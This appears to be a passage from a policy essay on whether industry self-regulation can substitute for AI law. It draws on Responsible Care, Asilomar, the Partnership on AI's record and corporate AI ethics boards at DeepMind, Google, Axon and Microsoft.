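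King and Lenox could not simply compare members with non-members, because firms had chosen whether to join. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals joined more often, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. Members might therefore have improved faster even if the programme did nothing, because dirty firms have cheap improvements left to make and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. To account for this, they adjusted for each firm's starting emissions, size, visibility and type of business.

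With these adjustments, members improved more slowly than non-members. After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone looking only at the total could easily have credited the programme.

The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. In a second analysis, King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they could estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left. Members still appeared to improve more slowly relative to their sectors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were more confident that membership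 did not speed up improvement. But their measure covered routine emissions rather than accidents, which were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. This seriously limits the lessons for AI, where the worst harms would also be rare.

King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not tell members apart. After an accident, a member could also argue that it had followed accepted practice. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the participants who most need to hide something. Dirty firms may have joined for better reasons, such as wanting advice. King and Lenox also found no sign that these firms rushed to join after 1990.

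These weaknesses were known long before 2016. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified the programme's collective-action problems, since every firm gains from the industry's good name whether or not it pays for its own clean-up. The industry later changed the programme. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. The best-known scheme without outside checks had therefore adopted them more than a decade before the AI companies planned their own body.

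### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared some of the resulting microbes might be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

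The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the same approach in June 1976. The guidelines were not a statute, but an institution that broke them could lose its federal grants. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them. Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977. No disaster followed, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

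Of the three cases, this one is the most favorable to the forecast. The researchers acted before any accident, and the country managed without a federal statute. But self-regulation lasted only two years, after which a government agency wrote the rules and could withhold money from those who broke them. The danger also turned out to be smaller than expected, which nobody in 2016 could assume about AI. AI researchers also met at Asilomar, in January 2017, and agreed on 23 principles. But large companies funded much of the leading AI research, so no public funder could enforce the principles there by withholding money.

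### The AI industry of 2016

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's findings on which self-regulatory programmes work. Effective programmes use pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also have impartial checks, often by third parties, and forums where members can revise the rules. Judging by the nuclear case, it also helps if an industry has few firms and an accident at one hurts them all.

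The condition the AI industry came closest to meeting was having few companies. Five companies were planning a joint body, and they and a few others did much of the leading research. But unlike a nuclear operator, which needs a licence, a start-up or university in 2016 could build AI systems without anyone's permission. A small group of companies could not be sure of including every developer that mattered.

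AI companies had little reason to think that one company's failure would hurt the others. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages after users provoked it, and withdrew it within a day. The episode embarrassed Microsoft but did little harm to its rivals. A catastrophe would probably have harmed them too, but the industry had not had one. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government already thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI companies had the advantage of starting earlier, but they were under less pressure to make their rules strict.

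Nobody inspected AI developers on the industry's behalf, and there was no agreement on what an inspector should measure. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI had no comparable register, so outsiders would have struggled to notice if its self-regulation had failed quietly.

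The industry also lacked a serious sanction. A company that left or was expelled from a joint body could keep building and selling AI. The companies could not easily have agreed on a harsher penalty, because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. A pact to delay risky products might have looked like a cartel. King and Lenox suggest that informed outsiders, such as a public regulator or an independent certifier, may have to impose the sanctions. In 2016 no agency had that role for general-purpose models.

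Given this record, it was reasonable to say in 2016 that law could wait while researchers worked out what the dangers were, but much less reasonable to expect voluntary codes to control a serious danger by themselves. INPO and the NIH guidelines had government power behind them. The early version of Responsible Care, which was more like the AI companies' plans, did not make its members improve faster.

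### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Self-regulation can stop a law from being passed even when the law is still needed. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the economic argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), and Lyon later explained it for general readers in *Green firms bearing gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine Regulation. Citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed. If an industry voluntarily deals with enough of the problem, citizens no longer gain enough from a law to justify the effort, and the industry avoids stricter rules.

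Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and cost the industry $80 million, and the public could certainly get it passed by spending $30 million on a campaign. If the industry does nothing, the public will campaign. The industry can prevent this with voluntary measures worth $71 million to the public, because a law would then add only $29 million. Suppose these measures cost the industry $45 million.

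| | The public wins a law | The industry acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the public | $100 million | $71 million |
| Cost of campaigning | $30 million | none |
| Public's net gain | $70 million | $71 million |
| Cost to the industry | $80 million | $45 million |

Both sides do better than they would under the law. Lyon argues that the public is unlikely to lose, because citizens who find the voluntary measures inadequate can still spend the resources they have saved on a campaign. But the result depends heavily on the cost of campaigning. If a campaign cost $90 million, measures worth $11 million would be enough to prevent it, and most of the problem would remain. There would then be no law because campaigning was expensive, even if the industry's conduct was not safe enough.

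The argument also depends on the public being able to judge what the voluntary measures achieve. If measures worth $20 million appear to be worth $71 million, nobody campaigns, and the public is $50 million worse off than it would have been with the law. King and Lenox saw this danger in Responsible Care. The industry was protecting its shared reputation, and a trade association can do that by improving its members' image without changing their conduct. Even honest self-regulation may take too long, and delay matters more if the harm is irreversible. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper in the Review of Economic Studies, modelled the interaction between regulators, firms and boycotts and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

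Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, promised to stop making these ozone-damaging chemicals by 1999, although an international agreement then required only a 50 per cent cut. The promise indicated to regulators that a full phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 governments agreed to one by 2000. DuPont gained more than its rivals because it was ahead in making substitutes. Lyon concludes that an industry acting together usually wants to avoid regulation, but a single firm may welcome rules it can meet more cheaply than its competitors. An AI company with better safety methods than its rivals might have the same incentive.

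In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the theory in experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that firms may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that costly regulation is unnecessary.

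The experiments measured people's demand for environmental rules, not whether legislatures passed them, and AI might be different because many people know little about what its developers do. The experiments also came too late to inform anyone writing in 2016. Still, officials and activists, who might be expected to be less swayed by a modest programme, responded in the same way as ordinary voters. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so a joint body that included all the leading AI companies could weaken demand for a law even if its rules required little of them.

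## What did the Partnership on AI do in its first ten years?

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, or the Partnership on AI for short. Google's DeepMind laboratory also took part. According to Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership*, the two co-chairs, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, immediately told journalists that the group was not a regulator and would not sanction companies that violated its ethics. The press had expected it to be a self-policing body.

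The founders also announced that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", as Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) added "for the moment at least". Horvitz still expected the group's research to be useful to officials. He said in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that it might guide them to specific contexts in which regulating AI would be appropriate, which suggests that keeping regulators away was not the group's only aim.

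### What members agreed to

The founders published eight tenets. Most concern openness, committing members to listen to the public, support open research, and try to make AI systems understandable. The sixth, which is the closest to a safety rule, commits members to ensuring that AI technology is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints", and to opposing uses that would violate human rights or international conventions.

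None of the tenets names a test that a company must run or a product that it must not sell. The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page states only that members "endeavor to uphold" them, so a company could fall well short and still claim to have tried. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes were similarly vague, but that programme at least made each company report on its own progress.

The founders took more care over who would control the new body. They planned a board of ten, split equally between the companies and outsiders. Apple joined early in 2017, and the board became six company directors, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat, and six directors from non-profit organisations. The bylaws require equal numbers from each side, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the findings of individual projects,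 a rule meant to stop companies from blocking research that threatens their profits. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a later change that allowed the board to grow to 18 and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders.

The founding companies paid for the early years with multi-year grants. For-profit partners now make an annual contribution, which they cannot earmark for a particular project. Foundations also give money, including $750,000 from the MacArthur Foundation in 2025. Companies provided 53 per cent of revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists 28 employees and revenue of $9.0 million for 2024, after a deficit of about $1.5 million the year before. A staff of that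 size could not have inspected the world's largest AI developers very thoroughly, even with their consent.

Nobody gave the Partnership on AI the job of regulating its members. Its account of its governance explains how an organisation applies to join and that the board must approve it, but includes no inspections, penalties or procedure for expulsion. The board may well be able to remove a partner. But these safeguards protect the Partnership's research from its members and don't control how the members build AI.

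### Who joined and who left

Nearly two dozen organisations joined the Partnership in May 2017, including Intel, Salesforce and several non-profits concerned with privacy and human rights (Xconomy, *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*). The Partnership had more than 70 members by October 2018 and more than 100 by 2020, over half of them non-profit or civic groups. Its annual report for 2025 lists about 140.

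Its most notable recruit of 2018 was the Chinese search company Baidu. Terah Lyons, then the executive director, described Baidu's joining as a step towards a global partnership, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group*. Baidu left within two years. Lyons said it had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, and Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, according to a Wired report excerpted on Slashdot (2020). Baidu is not on the 2025 list.

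Cost is a strange reason for a company of Baidu's size to leave the Partnership. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that each of the 23 for-profit members paid a low to mid six-figure sum, based on the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million. An equal share would have been about $350,000, or roughly 0.002 per cent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Wired that China and AI had become "a hot potato" since Baidu joined, so politics may have mattered more. The Partnership also had little leverage, because a company that left would have saved a trivial expense and taken away about 4 per cent of the Partnership's income.

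Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It said it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought the members disagreed too much for their joint work to be useful. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership supporting one.

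This was partly a disagreement that had existed from the start. When it joined, Access Now wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethics was not enough as a policy tool without new, binding safeguards. An organisation with that view was unlikely to be satisfied by a body that included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition. But Access Now's complaint that the companies had not changed was a factual claim, which the Partnership could have answered with examples.

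Lyons gave a partial answer in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). She said that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years, that changing an industry's practice takes time, and that involvement had already led corporate members to make "incremental choices". As examples, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest, overseen by the Partnership, to build software that detects deepfakes, and she cited work on fairness and transparency by companies she declined to name. Taking part in a contest requires very little of a large technology company, and outsiders can't check the second example without the companies' names.

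The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition without taking a position, and Lyons said it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. Yet that June, Amazon and Microsoft had both announced temporary halts to selling the technology to American police, a change of conduct that had a commercial cost. Public pressure explains the halts much better than the Partnership does, because they came during the largest protests in US history and after civil-liberties groups had campaigned for bans.

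Three other human-rights groups that VentureBeat named as members in 2020 are also missing from the 2025 list: Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. The list does not show why they left, and some persistent critics of the industry remain, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute. All the founding companies have remained members for ten years. The AI developers on the list include OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but two frontier developers, Anthropic and xAI, are absent.

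### What became of its guidance

The Partnership took its firmest stand on software used by American courts and prisons. In April 2019 it published a report on risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The report set out ten requirements for such tools and concluded that most were unmet. The following year the Partnership opposed PATTERN, a tool that the federal Bureau of Prisons was using to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline of its first decade, calls the tool racially biased.

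This shows that a body funded largely by technology companies could reject a use of algorithms outright. But courts and prison authorities decided whether to use these tools, so members had little to give up by agreeing. The Bureau kept using PATTERN, which the Justice Department had developed to carry out a 2018 statute. VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whether a particular company supported the criticism.

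The 2023 synthetic-media framework was more demanding for members. Synthetic media are images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered, and the framework covers the companies that build the tools, the people who use them and the platforms that distribute the results. It calls for them to obtain consent where appropriate and to tell audiences when content is synthetic. Ten organisations supported it at the launch. By 2024, 16 organisations, including Adobe, OpenAI, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, had reported on how they were applying it, and the total later reached 18.

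These case studies improve on early Responsible Care because the public can read them. But the supporters wrote about their own practices, and a company can relabel something it was already doing. A technical standard is stronger evidence of the Partnership's influence. The Partnership says that conversations at its 2019 members' meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate industry group with a standard for recording a file's origin and edits within the file. Large companies have since built the standard into their products. Having a forum probably helped, since such a record is useful only if competitors agree on its format. However, provenance labels protect people from deception, and a law requiring them would not be an AI safety law.

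The Partnership's work most relevant to AI safety law is its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, also from 2023. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The guidance recommended more precautions for more capable models, and it also varied its recommendations by how openly the developer planned to release the model. This was sensible, and some later laws also put heavier duties on the most capable models.

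Companies that changed a release because of this guidance are much harder to find. The Partnership's timeline lists supporters of the media framework but no adopters of the guidance. In 2025 the Partnership followed up with a study of how model providers were documenting their models' effects after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, cited the study in a report, though such a citation can at most help to shape soft law.

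Two smaller projects have clearer links to what companies did. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on hiring the workers who label and clean data for AI. That same year, Meta cited the Partnership's advice on publishing AI research responsibly when it released its language model OPT-175B. Meta gave access to the full model only to researchers who applied for it, which fits the advice, though Meta may have had its own reasons for caution. The DeepMind case is the best evidence that the Partnership changed a member's practice, but it concerns the treatment of workers rather than delaying a dangerous model.

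In 2020, the Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Unlike the emissions register that King and Lenox used, it depends mostly on news stories that people submit, so failures that companies keep quiet are usually missing from it.

### Its present position on law

The Partnership now works with lawmakers more than its founders suggested it would, but it still avoids the question of whether AI needs binding law. It held its first policy forum in 2023 and set up a policy committee. It later helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is co-regulation rather than self-regulation. Many other organisations took part, so it is hard to tell how much of the code is due to the Partnership.

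In its annual report for 2025, the Partnership neither calls for new AI statutes nor opposes them. It writes that AI governance needs clarity and alignment to avoid the harm that fragmented rules can do. Both a supporter of one strong federal law and a company that wants to get rid of state laws could agree with that. The Partnership's members include some who want bans and others who sell the products that would be banned, so they could hardly agree on anything more specific.

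For its tenth anniversary, the Partnership announced two projects that come closer to monitoring. One is a public website where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI responsible. The other is an annual report on whether those actions are producing results, guided by a working group that includes non-members. The Partnership said the field needs "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". Responsible Care lacked independent checking in its early years, so this could be a real improvement. However, the plan still relies on organisations to volunteer the information and includes no penalty for those that do badly.

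### Should it be judged as a forum?

The Partnership's best defence is that it never claimed to be a regulator. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, called it "a forum for open discussion", and Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, told a congressional subcommittee that its founders had hoped to create "a place for open critique and reflection". A power to punish might have ruined it for that purpose, because companies would have sent lawyers instead of researchers and admitted fewer problems in front of their critics. It has done fairly well as a forum. It has lasted ten years, kept fierce competitors talking to each other and to some of their opponents, and helped to produce a technical standard that no company could have established alone.

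This defence is mostly right, but the founders also made promises that a discussion forum can be held to. Suleyman wrote of building new models of "accountability", and the fourth tenet commits AI research to being accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. eWeek reported that the group would publish details of all its discussions and meetings. The Partnership fell short of these promises, because it rarely disclosed which members had worked on its papers and its director would not name the companies that had improved. Cathy O'Neil had complained in 2016 that insiders were settling AI ethics in private, and the Partnership only partly addressed her complaint by inviting more people to take part.

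People who expected the Partnership to make law unnecessary have a weaker position. Thierer and colleagues hoped that it would write codes of conduct, and it did, but nobody had to follow them. Because the companies did not try strict self-regulation here, the Partnership's record is not evidence that it fails, or that the industry could control a dangerous model without law. Such control would have required a body able to inspect its members and make them stop, and the founders had said on the first day that the Partnership was not such a body.

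## What became of corporate AI ethics boards?

A company controls what it builds and sells, so it can give its own ethics board far more power than the Partnership on AI had. It could let the board review every project and promise to follow its decisions, but few companies have done this.

### Advice, review and veto

Some boards only give advice on request, so the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. Others have the right to review certain products before launch. The company can still overrule them, but members who object may resign or complain in public. A board with a veto can block the product.

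Companies rarely give outsiders a veto. The groups that have blocked AI products or sales at large companies have mostly been committees of employees, who answer to the same executives as the people whose projects they review. OpenAI's non-profit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust differ because they have power over who runs the company.

### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature. DeepMind's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at almost any intellectual task, and they got Google to agree to an ethics board as part of the sale. Press accounts later described a legal agreement that would put the board in control of any such system DeepMind built.

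Outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about it several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters. DeepMind would not name the members. A company can reasonably keep unreleased research confidential without hiding its advisers' names, and anonymous advisers cannot put pressure on a company by resigning in public.

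DeepMind's leaders also sought legal independence from Google. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had negotiated for years and had proposed a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It had a strong bargaining position, since DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet, Google's parent, had waived £1.1 billion of its debt. The Journal also reported that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders presumably did not think the 2014 agreement protected them well enough, since they kept asking for independence.

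DeepMind's health division was much more open. In 2016 it asked nine outsiders to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted by the Science Media Centre, praised the panel for having "unfettered access", its own budget and freedom from non-disclosure agreements. The reviewers met four times a year and published annual reports, but they could not block a product.

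The reviewers also arrived too late to prevent the division's best-known mistake. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had agreed to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients. The finding was against the trust, not DeepMind. The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit that the regulator could publish. The reviewers could recommend such steps but had no statutory power to require them.

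In its response, DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had done too little to involve patients, and said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". That overstates how early it acted. New Scientist reported on the Royal Free data in April 2016. DeepMind Health (2017) dates the panel to February, only two months earlier, while the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, after the report.

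By June 2018 the reviewers were examining DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet and asking it to be "more transparent about its business model", according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). Five months later DeepMind announced that its kidney app, Streams, would move to Google, a decision in which the reviewers had no say. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company, and MIT Technology Review's *Google’s decision to absorb DeepMind’s health division has sparked privacy fears* said the move appeared to weaken that promise. DeepMind then disbanded the panel, telling reporters that a structure made for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one.

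### Google

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published its AI Principles. They listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The principles seem to have cost Google some business. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned away a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to, after an internal review raised concerns about racial and gender bias. This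 smaller case is more convincing because nothing in the report suggests that Google had another reason to refuse.

Google did much worse with outside advice. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, all chosen by Google. Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition, meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. The plan gave it no power to stop a product.

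Google's AI ethics council never met. Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google employees were petitioning against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The employees objected to the record of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, on transgender rights and immigration. Some critics also objected to a drone-company executive, as Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

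The principles lasted longer, but in February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In the new text, Google promised human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

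Google wrote the 2018 pledge, judged its own compliance and then withdrew it, after rivals such as OpenAI and Meta had opened their models to military users. The pledge may not have been wise, since a company can have good reasons to work for the armed forces of a democracy. But a pledge that a company can withdraw restrains it only until competition gives it a strong enough reason to do so. Legislatures repeal statutes too, but they have to vote in public, and the companies subject to a statute cannot repeal it themselves.

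### Axon

The best-documented outside board belonged to Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board as an experiment. Axon set it up in 2018 and picked the initial members, who then suggested and ratified others. By 2019 the board had 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers, a community representative and former police chiefs. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it away.

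Board members signed non-disclosure agreements covering unreleased products, but said Axon had never refused their requests for information. Axon also promised to discuss ethically risky products with them before launch. The board therefore had a right of review, but according to the report its purpose was "not to formally approve particular products".

Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates whom Axon invited to join its ethics board declined, despite the promise of access. In April 2018, about 40 groups told the board in an open letter that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical in all circumstances, and that no review would be legitimate unless it centred on people in heavily policed communities.

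In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop face-matching products because it found the technology too unreliable, and less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed to keep it off its cameras. This was a success for the board, since police agencies wanted the technology and Axon dominated the American market for body cameras. But Axon gave up fairly little by agreeing. It had told the board that none of its staff were then working on face matching for a product, and batteries could not have powered continuous face scanning through an officer's shift. California's legislature was also considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras, as ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* pointed out on the day Axon agreed. The state enacted a three-year ban that autumn.

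In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence-plate readers. The withdrawal is arguably better evidence of the board's influence than the face-recognition decision, because Axon had already built the tool.

The board's relationship with Axon broke down over a drone armed with a Taser. Members spent more than a year considering it, and in spring 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools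 and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had accepted being overruled before, but that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Smith paused the project the same day. The resignations stopped the project, at least for a time, which the vote had not done, but they left the board unable to do this again.

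Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that the council's website offered no public reports or operating principles. Axon had also removed the old board's reports from its own site. In 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and said it was still exploring the Taser drone, although it had not sold one.

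Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025. About 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, tested cameras that could match faces against watch lists of 7,065 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not see the matches while on patrol, and staff reviewed them later. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the trial as research. He said that the technology had become much more accurate and that the new council had contributed insights.

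This did not by itself go against the 2019 decision, because the old board had left open whether better technology might be acceptable later. But the board had asked for equal performance across races as well as greater accuracy. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations.

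The trial also led to a legal dispute, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Alberta's privacy commissioner said she had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they only had to submit a privacy assessment. Legal duties can therefore be weak or unclear too, though the police still had to tell a public official what they were doing.

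Even when it worked well, the board did not present itself as a substitute for law. It said its work was important partly because government regulation was absent, and it opposed any jurisdiction adopting face recognition without an open democratic process. Law professor Ryan Calo, who had warned in 2017 that ethical standards lacked hard enforcement, later joined the board and was among those who resigned. After resigning, he told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

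### Microsoft

Microsoft relied mainly on its own employees. In 2017 its leaders set up a committee called Aether, short for AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research, to advise them on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, one of the first co-chairs of the Partnership on AI, helped lead it. In April 2018 GeekWire reported Horvitz as saying that Microsoft had cut off "significant sales" on the committee's advice and restricted how some other customers could use its technology. He named no customers, so outsiders could not check this.

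A year later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said more specifically that the company had refused to supply face recognition for police cars and body cameras in California because it would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and members of minorities. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire software that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces. Aether's role in these decisions is unclear. But Microsoft gave up products and sales it could have kept, which is better evidence that internal rules can bind a company than anything Google's outside council produced.

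Microsoft's commitment looked weaker when generative AI became its main commercial opportunity. Its ethics and society team helped product designers put the company's principles into practice. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the last members of the team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting that October, an executive told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". Former members of the team said that Microsoft had begun testing an image generator with the public without adopting the protections they had proposed for artists.

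Microsoft kept Aether and its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that it had increased its overall investment in the field. The company may have employed more people on responsible AI in total, but it had removed staff who worked closely with designers just as it was rushing to release the products.

### Do written principles change what people do?

Companies often published principles in the hope that employees would apply them without a board's oversight. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a similar idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is the main professional society for computer scientists. The researchers gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical choices at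 work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and found no effect.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Participants answered questions about hypothetical situations, where people may know the respectable answer without help, and nobody could discipline them for a bad choice. With 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. It is still good evidence that showing people a list of principles probably does little.

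Research on business ethics has produced more mixed results. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of company codes in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008). About a third found codes effective, another third found no significant relationship, and most of the rest found weak or mixed effects. The studies' definitions and methods differed so much that an average of their results would mean little. Companies that adopt codes may also differ from those that don't, the same difficulty King and Lenox faced with the chemical industry.

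Enforcement seems to account for part of the disagreement. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, pooled decades of research on unethical decisions at work. Once other features of the organisation were taken into account, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. This fits the cases at Google and Microsoft, where principles mattered most when a committee could use them to turn away a customer.

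### Failure and lack of power

Google's external council collapsed over its membership before it reviewed anything, so it provides little evidence about whether outside review works. DeepMind's original board is also hard to judge, because its reported power depended on an invention that DeepMind had not made, and the company kept the board's work secret. Neither case shows that a board with real power would fail.

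DeepMind Health's panel and Axon's board are fairer tests. Both saw unreleased or sensitive work and raised problems that the companies had handled badly. Axon's board failed because the company ignored its right to be consulted, and the members' only remedy was to leave. DeepMind Health's reviewers seem to have done their job until the company abolished the panel. Better advisers would not have solved either problem, because the chief executive or parent company could still decide when to take their advice.

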